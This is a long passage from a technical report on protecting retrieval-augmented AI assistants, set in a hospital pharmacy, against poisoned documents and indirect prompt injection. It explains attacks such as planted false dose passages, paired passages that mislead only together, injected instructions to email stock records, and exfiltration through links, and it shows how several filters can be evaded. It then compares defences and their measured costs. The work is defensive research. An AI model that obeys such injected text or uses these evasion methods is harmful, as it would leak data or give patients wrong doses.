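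Two Anthropic reports, as described by VentureBeat, show how much safeguards add to a model's own resistance to injected instructions. In a coding environment, single attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them, a reduction of about 70%. For an earlier Claude model that operated a graphical interface, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of only 27%. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits the view that screening works best against people who don't keep trying, and somebody who can edit a public page can keep trying for as long as the page stays up.

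## Detecting passages planted to make answers wrong

What *Retrieved But Not Reliable* calls misleading evidence is harder to recognise than an injected instruction because it reads like any other text. In an example from *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), five planted passages state that a football statistics body voted Peter Schmeichel the world's best defender in 1992, when he actually won the award for goalkeepers. Changing one word would make each passage true, so the grammar and tone don't reveal the error.

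Software that doesn't have the right answer can only compare a retrieved passage with something else, such as ordinary prose, the question, the other retrieved passages or the model's knowledge. Each comparison relies on an assumption about how attackers write, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

### Unusual wording

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a passage of n tokens, let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Then:

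perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A filter discards passages whose perplexity is above a threshold, on the assumption that planted text is less natural than genuine text.

The planted product recommendations showed that the assumption fails when the false text is fluent. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRIS* that false passages written by a language model are often more fluent than genuine web text.

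A small change to a genuine leaflet is just as hard to detect. If changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" makes one token ten times less probable in a 200-token passage, the perplexity rises by only about 1.2%, because 10^(1/200) is about 1.012. Perplexity probably varies far more than that between genuine leaflets.

### Passages too close to the question

The simpler version of the PoisonedRAG attack puts the question at the start of each planted passage so that the index ranks the passage highly. One of TRIS's three filters, which run between retrieval and the model, checks for this pattern. It measures how many words and short phrases the question shares with the first 20 tokens of a passage, and discards the passage if the overlap exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, this filter alone reduced the attack success rate from 67% to 4% and took about 8 milliseconds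 per question.

An attacker can get past the filter by rewording the question. When Munir and colleagues tried this, an average of 4.97 of the 5 planted passages were still among the 50 retrieved, and the filter discarded only 0.01 passages per question. The filter could also discard legitimate text, since patient leaflets often use questions as headings.

### Passages too close to each other

An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually makes them all support the same false answer, so their vectors lie close together. In 896 of 900 test cases, Jiao and colleagues found that the planted passages were closer to each other on average than to the honest ones. GuardRAG uses this to remove them:

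1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, and drops near-duplicates (those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98).
2. It measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and sets a threshold in the middle of the largest gap.
3. It groups passages that lie closer together than the threshold. If the threshold comes out above 0.702, it skips the grouping and keeps everything.
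4. It scores each group of three or more passages and deletes the one with the highest score.

The score is high for a large, tightly packed group that is close to the question:

score = r × log(n + 1) / d

Here r is the cosine similarity between the question and the group's centre, n is the number of passages and d is their average distance from the centre. For the question about Schmeichel, the five planted passages each had a neighbour at a distance of 0.32–0.36. For the other five passages, the nearest neighbour was at 0.61–0.95. This gave a threshold of 0.486. GuardRAG deleted the five planted passages, and the model answered correctly.

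The researchers tested GuardRAG on 100 questions from each of three collections, Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from more than one passage) and MS MARCO (which consists of web pages). With five planted passages per question, GuardRAG reduced the attack success rate from 77–87% to 2–8% for Llama-2-13B, and from 23–40% to 0–8% for GPT-4o. When an attacker could test passages against GuardRAG and choose ones that lay further apart, the success rate fell only from 77% to 23%.

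With GuardRAG switched on and no attack, 90% of answers were correct. The paper doesn't report the figure without GuardRAG, so the loss of accuracy on clean questions is unknown. When the researchers added honest passages that paraphrased each other, accuracy fell to 72%, because GuardRAG flagged groups of passages as suspicious and deleted an average of 3.56 passages per question. A pharmacy would often encounter such passages, since different manufacturers' leaflets for the same drug use very similar wording.

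In one example, five planted passages and four honest ones about a town in Pennsylvania formed a single group. GuardRAG deleted all nine and left only an advertisement for flats. The model still named the right county, presumably from its training data.

GuardRAG never deletes a group of fewer than three passages, so it can't remove one or two planted passages that stand apart from the rest. If several genuine passages agree closely, it could delete those and leave the planted ones.

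TRIS also groups passages by similarity but takes the opposite approach, sorting 50 retrieved passages into three groups and keeping only the largest. That group usually consists of genuine passages when 5 of the 50 are planted, but if 5 of only 10 are planted, the tightest group is usually the planted one. Which group to keep therefore depends on the attacker's share of the retrieved passages, which the defender doesn't know. When TRIS had only five passages to sort, the attack succeeded 85–93% of the time.

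### Unusual influence on the answer

A planted passage has to change the answer, so a defence can look for passages with unusual influence on it. The most direct method is to remove one passage at a time and see whether the answer changes. For ten passages, this takes eleven runs of the model, including one with all ten present. A faster method uses attention, the weights a model gives earlier tokens as it writes. Software adds up the attention each passage receives and removes any passage that receives far more than the others.

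Both methods assume that a false passage dominates the answer while genuine passages share their influence. In a pharmacy, this assumption will often be wrong. If only one of ten passages states the maximum dose, that passage should determine the answer. The removal test also fails when several planted passages give the same false answer, because removing one leaves the others in place. The attention test requires access to the model's internal weights, which commercial APIs don't normally provide.

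In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an attention filter against three earlier attacks and their own new one. On Natural Questions, none of the earlier attacks succeeded more than 16.7% of the time, but the new one did 72.3% of the time. The new attack uses two passages that mislead the model only when combined, so neither has to stand out.

### Disagreement with the model's own knowledge

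The third TRIS filter has a language model answer the question without any passages, then summarise each passage's claim and compare it with that answer. The filter drops a passage only if the passage clearly contradicts the answer and shows no sign of being a legitimate update, and it keeps any passage the model is unsure about.

This filter relies on the model having learned the right answer in training and on that answer still being right. If a regulator lowers a dose limit, the correct leaflet will contradict what the model learned. The exception for updates is meant to protect such a leaflet, but an attacker can also present a false dose as an update. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the filter made no judgement and kept all 50 genuine passages, and the other two filters removed all 30 planted ones.

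The third filter is most useful against an attacker who rewords the question. On Natural Questions, that attack succeeded 45% of the time with no defence, 32% with the first two filters and 15% with all three. The third filter added 16–19 seconds per question, so TRIS normally uses it only when the first two disagree. The table shows results for this default configuration against an attacker who repeats the question word for word.

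| Collection | Attack success without / with TRIS | Correct answers, no attack and no TRIS | Correct answers under attack, without / with TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% / 3% | 76% | 33% / 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% / 14% | 74% | 13% / 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% / 4% | 82% | 32% / 76% |

With TRIS, accuracy under attack was 2, 16 and 6 points below the level without an attack. The researchers call this "clean accuracy", but they measured it with planted passages in the collection. They don't report accuracy with TRIS on a clean collection, so its effect on accuracy for ordinary questions is also unknown. They attribute the large gap on HotpotQA to the removal of genuine evidence, though the 14% of attacks that still succeeded could explain most of it.

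Most of the attacks that still succeeded used passages that copied the style of a genuine article and changed only the answer. These passages didn't repeat the question, they grouped with the genuine passages, and their false answer was plausible to the model. A genuine leaflet with one altered dose would have the same features.

### Answering from each passage separately

Another approach limits how much any single passage can affect the answer, without trying to recognise the bad ones. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this isolate-then-aggregate in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. In the simplest form of their system, RobustRAG, the software gives the model ten passages one at a time and combines the ten answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer that was based on it.

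Combining the answers is difficult because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" mean the same thing in different words. RobustRAG has two ways of doing it:

- **Keywords.** The software extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and keeps the frequent ones. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords, without any of the passages.
- **Token probabilities.** The model writes one answer token by token. At each step, the software combines the next-token probabilities from the separate prompts. No probability can exceed 1, so each prompt has a limited effect on the total.

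The software can also put several passages in each prompt, which helps when an answer depends on more than one passage. But grouping ten passages in pairs gives only five answers, so two planted passages could corrupt two of five answers instead of two of ten.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, object that reducing answers to keywords or probabilities loses information, which hurts longer answers most. Their method uses the separate answers only to choose passages:

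1. The language model answers the question from each passage separately.
2. A smaller model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. Ten passages make 45 pairs.
3. The software finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked passages.
4. The language model writes the final answer from the full text of the passages in that set.

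Finding the largest set requires checking every possible subset. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets and twenty have about a million, which a computer can check quickly. For longer lists, the researchers draw smaller samples in which more reliable passages are more likely to appear, then combine the results.

### Ten passages, with two corrupted and then six

Suppose a pharmacist asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug. Before any attack, eight of the ten retrieved passages give 40 mg and two don't mention a dose. An attacker then plants passages that give 400 mg, and these push others out of the top ten. In the worst case, they displace only passages that give the correct dose.

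| | No attack | Two corrupted | Six corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that give 40 mg | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Passages that give 400 mg | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Passages without a dose | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result of a vote | 40 mg | 40 mg | 400 mg |
| Pairs of answers that contradict each other | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Largest set without contradictions | All 10 | 6 correct, 2 without a dose | 6 false, 2 without a dose |

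With two corrupted passages, the correct dose wins the vote six to two. If the keyword method keeps only keywords found in at least three answers, it drops "400" and keeps "40". ReliabilityRAG also selects the group with the correct dose, because the passages without a dose contradict no other passage and join the larger group.

With six corrupted passages, every method returns 400 mg. Both attacks produce the same pattern of contradictions, with 12 contradictions and a largest set of eight passages, so no calculation based on that pattern alone can show which passages are corrupted.

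For a simple vote, it's easy to work out how many corrupted passages the answer can withstand. Let t be the number of passages that support the true answer before the attack, and f the number that support the most common wrong answer. At worst, c corrupted passages take c votes from the true answer and give c votes to the wrong one. The true answer still wins if:

t − c > f + c, or t − f > 2c

In the example, 8 − 0 > 2c holds for up to three corrupted passages, whatever they contain and however much the attacker knows about the defence. Four can tie the vote. This kind of result is called a certificate. Unlike a test against known attacks, it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

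The hospital sees the votes only after any attack has happened. If six passages agree and at most two of the ten are corrupted, at least four uncorrupted passages support the answer. But the hospital can't tell from the passages that at most two are corrupted, so it needs another reason to believe this, such as knowing who can write to the collection.

Xiang and colleagues calculated certificates for their own methods, mostly assuming that one passage in ten was corrupted. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. The researchers could certify that the answer would stay correct for 38% of the questions. The other 33% that it answered correctly may also be safe, but this has not been proven. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of two actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

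ReliabilityRAG's guarantee depends on how accurately the smaller model detects contradictions. If it makes no errors, the selected set contains exactly the uncorrupted passages whenever fewer than half of the retrieved passages are corrupted. If it makes errors, the proof covers only cases where at most one fifth are corrupted, and the chance of selecting a corrupted passage shrinks as more passages are retrieved.

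The proof also limits how often the model may report a contradiction between two honest answers. The limit is μ/m, where m is the number of honest passages and μ is less than ½. With eight honest passages, the rate must therefore be below 6.25%. The model that Shen and colleagues used makes errors on about 9% of ordinary test pairs, although that figure includes other kinds of error. The theorem also applies only when there are "large enough" numbers of passages. For ten passages, experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

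### Attacks outside the guarantees

Jiao and colleagues tested both methods with three and then five planted passages among ten. The ranges in the table cover the three collections.

| Model and defence | Attack success, three of ten planted | Attack success, five of ten planted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, no defence | 68–74% | 77–87% |
| Llama-2-13B, RobustRAG | 20–33% | 62–76% |
| Llama-2-13B, ReliabilityRAG | 12–18% | 30–48% |
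| GPT-4o, no defence | 22–32% | 23–40% |
| GPT-4o, RobustRAG | 24–30% | 30–37% |
| GPT-4o, ReliabilityRAG | 14–20% | 37–46% |

When half the passages were planted, GPT-4o did worse on two of the three collections with ReliabilityRAG than with no defence. If the method selects the planted passages, it removes the genuine ones that a strong model might otherwise have relied on.

These figures come from the developers of a competing defence, and a defence's results can depend heavily on its settings. When Munir and colleagues changed one RobustRAG threshold, the success rate of attacks on HotpotQA fell from 13.3% to 3.3% and accuracy rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, though they tested only 30 questions.

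The attack in *InceptionRAG* plants only two passages among ten, which is within ReliabilityRAG's limit of one fifth. *InceptionRAG* tests the attack mainly on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG's selection method | 56.5% | 78.6% | 76.0% |
| Attention filter | 72.3% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| Language model as judge | 48.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
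| Filter for unusual keyword density | 40.6% | 15.3% | 57.0% |
| RAGDefender, another filter | 28.9% | 24.4% | 42.3% |

These results don't refute ReliabilityRAG's theorem, because the proof assumes that a corrupted passage, read alone, produces an answer that contradicts the answers from honest passages. These corrupted passages need not do that. ReliabilityRAG then puts the selected passages back into one prompt, where the two can jointly affect the answer.

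A vote on answers drawn from separate passages never combines the passages. In *InceptionRAG*, such a vote consistently reduced the attack's success, but it noticeably lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, where correct answers also depend on combining passages. The pharmacy would have the same problem with a question about a patient who has kidney disease and takes two drugs.

More capable models were easier to mislead in this way. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% against the much smaller Llama-2-7B. However, the attacker could ask the system up to 25 trial questions per target and read the answers, which an outsider couldn't do with a hospital's internal assistant.

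In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one passage per question and reported success rates of 61–91% across the same three collections and four small models. On MS MARCO, the search returned a planted passage for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61–63% of all questions. The models therefore nearly always gave the false answer when the search returned a planted passage.

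The test collections were far smaller than the originals. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues used 115–127 honest passages for 100 questions, so a model usually had about one relevant honest passage to counter the false one. On average, more than two of the five retrieved passages were planted, most of them for other questions. The researchers didn't test any defences. A vote should withstand one planted passage if three honest ones answer the question, but would tie if only one did.

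This kind of tie could easily occur in the pharmacy, because the manufacturer's pack may contain only one passage on a drug's maximum dose. A vote would not have helped in the experiment with the validly signed but poisoned pack either, because each prompt contained three passages and nearly all of them were planted.

### Reputation and independence of sources

If a company issues a press release and ten news sites reprint it, a vote counts ten passages in favour even though they all come from one source. An attacker can do the same with ten websites. GuardRAG's check for near-duplicates would remove exact copies but keep most rewritten ones.

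A better rule would give each origin one vote. In the example with six corrupted passages, suppose all six came from one website and the two correct ones came from different publishers. The right dose would then win by two to one instead of losing by six to two. The software would need provenance data, such as who owns each site and which earlier document a text copies. An attacker can still register six domains under different names, so the rule makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. None of the defences described above groups passages by origin, and nobody has measured how much doing so would help.

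Many sources are partly dependent. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what they are worth together:

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten sources count as ten independent sources if ρ is 0, about 1.8 if ρ is 0.5, and one if ρ is 1. The correlation between web pages is hard to measure, but the example shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large majority.

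A defense can consider the reputation of sources as well as the number of passages that agree. ReliabilityRAG judges reputation by either the search ranking or a weight between 0 and 1, such as PageRank, which rates a page by the links it receives from other well-linked pages. Shen and colleagues argue that attackers struggle to reach the top of web search results because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues had rejected rankings as evidence because attackers can manipulate them.

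Which view is right depends on what the ranking measures. In a vector index, it measures only similarity to the question. When Munir and colleagues ran the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions without a defence, a planted passage ranked first for every question. If four passages in the example above were corrupted, the vote would be tied four to four, and ReliabilityRAG would choose the side with the highest-ranked passage. In a vector index, that would probably be the attacker's side.

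Even a good measure of a site's reputation isn't a reliable guide to everything on the site. In the study of deep-research agents, the planted comments were effective because they were on well-known sites that searches kept returning.

The pharmacy can set its own weights, for instance by making the regulator's record and the manufacturer's leaflet count for more than any number of web pages on a question about doses. Those two sources aren't fully independent, because regulators compile many of their records from what companies submit, so a mistake in a company's submission may appear in both. Comparing them is still useful against an attacker, who would have to change both copies, and any difference gives the pharmacist a reason to check before relying on either.

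## Limiting what unverified content can do

Some false or malicious passages will get past every check described so far, so the hospital should decide in advance what such content is allowed to affect. A web page may reasonably affect a summary of news about a drug shortage, but it should not affect who receives the hospital's stock records.

### From provenance to a trust label

The hospital's software knows where a passage came from when it fetches it. A trust label keeps a short form of that provenance attached to the passage, and to anything derived from it, until the assistant answers or acts. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give all data two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter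 label of each kind:

- trusted + untrusted = untrusted
- readable by A, B and C + readable by B, C and D = readable by B and C

A language model combines everything in its prompt, and nobody can reliably tell which passages influenced its output. Its output is therefore untrusted if it has read nine signed leaflets and one unverified web page.

The scheme depends on the software that assigns the first label. The manufacturer's pack can count as trusted because the hospital has verified its signature, while a web page stays untrusted even if it came over a secure connection. One item may need several labels. For instance, mail servers can authenticate an email's sending address, but anybody could have written the body. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out two ways that labelling can go wrong.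 A system may treat data as trusted because somebody forgot to label it, and a user may paste text from a web page into a question, which gives the text the same label as the user's own words.

A label has no effect until something enforces it. Enforcing it with ordinary software is stronger than giving the model the label and relying on the model to follow it.

### Marking outside text in the prompt

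Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. In the simplest version, the developer puts the document between two markers and tells the model never to obey instructions between them. An attacker who guesses the closing marker can write it into a web page and add instructions after it, as though the document had ended, so the software should choose the markers at random or delete any copies of them from the document before adding the real ones.

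*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) also describes datamarking, which repeats a special token throughout the document. With a caret as the token, "Store below 25 °C" might become "Store^below^25^°C", so even a short extract is marked as external.

Google tried a version of spotlighting that inserts a token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an attack, and the model still summarised emails about as well as it did without the tokens. This suggests that the tokens help less by showing the model where text came from than by disrupting the wording of familiar attacks, which would explain why adaptive attackers defeated spotlighting so easily. A hospital would also have to test whether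 the model still reads a dose correctly when a token splits it.

### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers can also train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which prioritizes instructions by source. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the usual order as the developer's system instructions, then the user's instructions, then tool output. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the method to researchers who trained GPT-3.5 to follow a three-level hierarchy, using invented conflicts between instructions. The paper extends the hierarchy to five levels.

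The hierarchy determines which instruction a model should follow when instructions conflict. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the intended behaviour as allowing a model to follow a lower-level instruction if it doesn't contradict a higher-level one. A web page that asks the assistant to mention a particular brand might not contradict anything the pharmacist said, so the assistant could follow it.

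StruQ separates the request from the data more strictly. The software puts each in its own part of the prompt, marked by reserved tokens, and deletes those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the markers. The developers then train the model to answer only the request, using examples whose data contains injected instructions. A model without this training may ignore the markers, as *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes, so a hospital can't simply add StruQ to a commercial model.

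*SecAlign* (2024) uses pairs of answers for the training. For a prompt x that contains an injected instruction, the good answer y₁ responds to the user's request and the bad answer y₂ responds to the injection. Training minimises:

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more probable and the bad one less probable, compared with the original model. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) creates the pairs without human labour. It inserts an instruction from one example at a random position in the data of another, and has the original model answer each instruction separately. The trained model runs no slower than the original.

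*May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks, and of the strong computer-optimised attacks in its original tests, to about zero. According to Narisetty and colleagues, later attacks designed around the models' internal architecture succeeded up to 85–95% of the time against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor. Those attackers knew the models' internal workings, which someone planting text for a commercial model usually doesn't. Training is therefore worthwhile, and probably contributes to the newest models' low attack success rates, but it doesn't guarantee protection.

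Training a model to obey privileged text more reliably also increases the harm done when untrusted text is mislabeled as privileged. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that cause this mislabeling by forging the markers of a more privileged source inside a tool's output.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text and has no tools.

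CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this idea. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planner turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever it needs a fact from a document. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. An injected instruction can change a value but can't add a line to the program.

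FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or to the quarantined model without seeing its contents. It can also open the variable, but everything it requests afterwards counts as untrusted.

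Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy. Two rules cover most cases:

- **Trusted action:** the planner decided on the call before untrusted text entered its context.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it.

### A web page that asks for stock records

Suppose a pharmacist asks the assistant to find out about a shortage of an antibiotic and tell ward 4 how much the hospital has. One web page on the shortage contains an injected instruction to email the hospital's stock records to an outside address. With FIDES, the request could proceed as follows:

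1. The planner searches the web. The software labels the page untrusted and readable by anyone, and stores it in a variable.
2. The planner looks up the stock record, which is trusted but readable only by hospital staff.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the page. This model may try to obey the injected instruction, but all it can do is write text, which the software stores in another untrusted variable.
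4. The planner sends ward 4 the stock figure and the summary.

No model that can send email has read the injected instruction. But the planner might still open the page, since Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes retrieved or opened data it didn't need. The instruction could then lead the planner to request the email, and the rules would have to block that request.

| | Message to ward 4 | Email to the outside address |
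|---|---|---|
| Planner's context | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Who may read the stock record | Hospital staff | Hospital staff |
| Who would receive it | Hospital staff | An outsider |
| Trusted-action rule | Fails | Fails |
| Permitted-flow rule | Passes | Fails |
| Result if one rule is enough | Sent | Blocked |

In its tests, FIDES allowed an email if it passed either rule. The software doesn't have to recognise the page as malicious, so rewording or translating the instruction doesn't help the attacker.

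The hospital needs a stricter rule if the pharmacist asks the assistant to send the stock figure to the supplier's address given on the page. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an address that the quarantined model extracts from an email remains untrusted, so a policy can refuse to send to it. The trusted-action rule in the FIDES tests didn't refuse untrusted recipients, because it checked only where the decision to send came from, not the labels of the arguments. A strict policy would also block the supplier's genuine address, since the label doesn't show whether the address is right.

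Both systems can still leak information through the pattern of their actions. If a program opens one supplier's website when stock is low and another's when it isn't, the suppliers learn something about the stock even though nobody sent them a record. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, including one that used an error the attacker had triggered.

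### Blocked attacks and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES let none through with the rules switched on, but 21 succeeded without them because nothing prevented the planner from opening untrusted variables and acting on them.

The price was a lower share of completed tasks. These figures are for runs without an attack.

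| Tasks | GPT-4o, no defence | GPT-4o with FIDES | o1, no defence | o1 with FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, handled the variables better than GPT-4o. Banking results improved little because many of the tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported a smaller loss, from 84% of AgentDojo tasks completed without a defence to 77% with CaMeL.

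The newest comparison, from November 2026, is much less favourable to CaMeL. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) ran AgentDojo on 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. It compared CaMeL with its own system and three others that enforce limits written by the agent's model, such as a list of permitted calls. Each system faced 13,935 attacks.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
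|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL remained secure, but small models often couldn't write a program that ran. One model failed in 68% of cases. In the Gemma 4 family, the failure rate fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest, so the table is weak evidence of how CaMeL would perform with a leading commercial model.

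In CapLite, ordinary software rather than the model derives the security rules from the tool descriptions. The planner has to commit to every action that changes or sends something before it reads any data, and the software rejects an action unless the user's request states the recipient, amount or other object it affects. This prevents an injected instruction from adding an email, but it also excludes tasks in which the recipient appears only in a document. In the tests, a task counted as failed if CapLite had to ask the user.

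AgentDojo may also overstate how well systems that plan in advance perform. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan partway through. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and that include helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL and DRIFT completed far fewer tasks in these conditions. A fixed plan may suit a pharmacist's routine requests, but it would not suit following a recall notice step by step.

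### False facts in permitted answers

These designs control actions, but a false statement can do harm through a permitted action. In the shortage example, the rules correctly allow the message to ward 4. If the web page falsely lists a substitute as safe in pregnancy, the quarantined model may repeat the claim in its summary, and the ward will read it.

The benchmark results largely leave out attacks that only change the assistant's answer. One AgentDojo attack, for example, tries only to make the assistant recommend a place to visit. Costa and colleagues didn't count such cases as successful attacks on FIDES, because they neither changed its plan nor leaked data. Xu and colleagues excluded the same attack from their attack success rate and say CapLite doesn't defend against it. A score of zero therefore means no forbidden action occurred, but the answers could still have been wrong.

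Even a one-word answer from an untrusted source can cause harm. FIDES can let the planner see a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model and still permit the planner's next action, on the reasoning that one bit can't contain an instruction. But an attacker who controls the page may also control the answer. If the question is whether a recall covers the hospital's batch, a false "no" leaves recalled medicine on the shelf.

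The hospital can apply labels to answers as well as actions. It could let the assistant take doses only from the regulator's record and the manufacturer's pack, and show anything from the web separately with its source. Costa and colleagues suggest either showing the user the untrusted label or blocking the text, though they warn that using only trusted text could significantly reduce what the assistant can do. Neither measure would catch the poisoned pack with a valid signature, because its false passages would also be labelled as trusted.

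### Outbound links and least privilege

An assistant can send data out without an email tool. If its answer contains an image whose web address ends in the stock figures, the pharmacist's browser sends those figures to the image's server when it loads the image. A link does the same when somebody clicks it. FIDES therefore blocks messages that contain untrusted links unless the planner decided to send them in a trusted context. In Workspace, its office software, Google uses a central policy engine to remove or rewrite unsafe links and to control which tools an assistant may use in sequence. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that staff can change these settings faster than they can retrain a model.

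Even fetching a page sends data, because the address goes to the server. Xu and colleagues tested attacks that told agents to open an attacker's address with a read-only tool. Of 168 attempts, 85 succeeded against agents without a defence and 69 against IPIGuard, which allows such tools automatically. None succeeded against CaMeL or CapLite. The pharmacy's software could let the assistant open only addresses that exactly match those the search engine returned, so that the model can't add stock figures to the end of one. EchoLeak showed that attackers look for gaps in link filters, so a firewall should also restrict which servers the assistant can reach directly.

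Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that answers questions about doses doesn't need to read stock records, and one that prepares orders can save a draft for a person to submit. When a simple filter required GPT-4o to choose the necessary tools before reading any data, successful attacks in Costa and colleagues' tests fell from 152 to 20. The remaining attacks could use tools that the task needed.

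Progent applies least privilege to each tool call through rules about the tool and its arguments. In a small test on one 7-billion-parameter model, Narisetty and colleagues found that it reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to mislead the model that updates Progent's rules succeeded no more often, at 2.6%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 45% to 27%. The researchers work for a security vendor, their results aren't peer-reviewed, and they acknowledge that this second attack may have been weak.

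Dividing the work between several assistants helps only if the messages they exchange carry the labels. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes injected instructions that pass from one agent to another. If the pharmacy's web-reading assistant sends a summary to its ordering assistant, the ordering assistant must treat that summary as untrusted.

### Asking a person to confirm

When a rule blocks an action, the software can ask the user to approve it. This lets the pharmacist send the stock figure to a supplier's genuine address, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this confirmation fatigue and measures how far labels can reduce the number of requests.

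In tests on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an assistant that needed approval for every consequential action made an average of 48.2 requests over all the tasks it completed. Asking only when an action failed a label check reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. Prudentia, the researchers' own system, gives the planner the rules so that it can avoid breaking them, and completed 59.1% of the tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the assistant without labels.

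Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. In one of the researchers' examples, an email lists ten jobs, so one request replaces ten. But vouching for the email also covers any instruction injected into it. Before vouching, the pharmacist would have to see exactly the text that the model will read, including anything the email program normally hides.

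Kolluri and colleagues counted requests and assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and reject malicious ones. They didn't test this assumption with real users, who may be tired or in a hurry. An attacker can also try to deceive the user, for example with a page that gives a plausible reason for sending the stock records.

If the model writes the request, an injected instruction may influence how it describes the action, so ordinary software should fill in the recipient, the data and the source of each from the tool call and its labels. For the email in the example, the pharmacist would see a request to send stock records to an outside address that came from a web page. The hospital can keep these requests rare by letting routine messages to wards through and forbidding some actions outright, such as sending patient records to an address found on the web.

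## Monitoring feeds and responding to tampering

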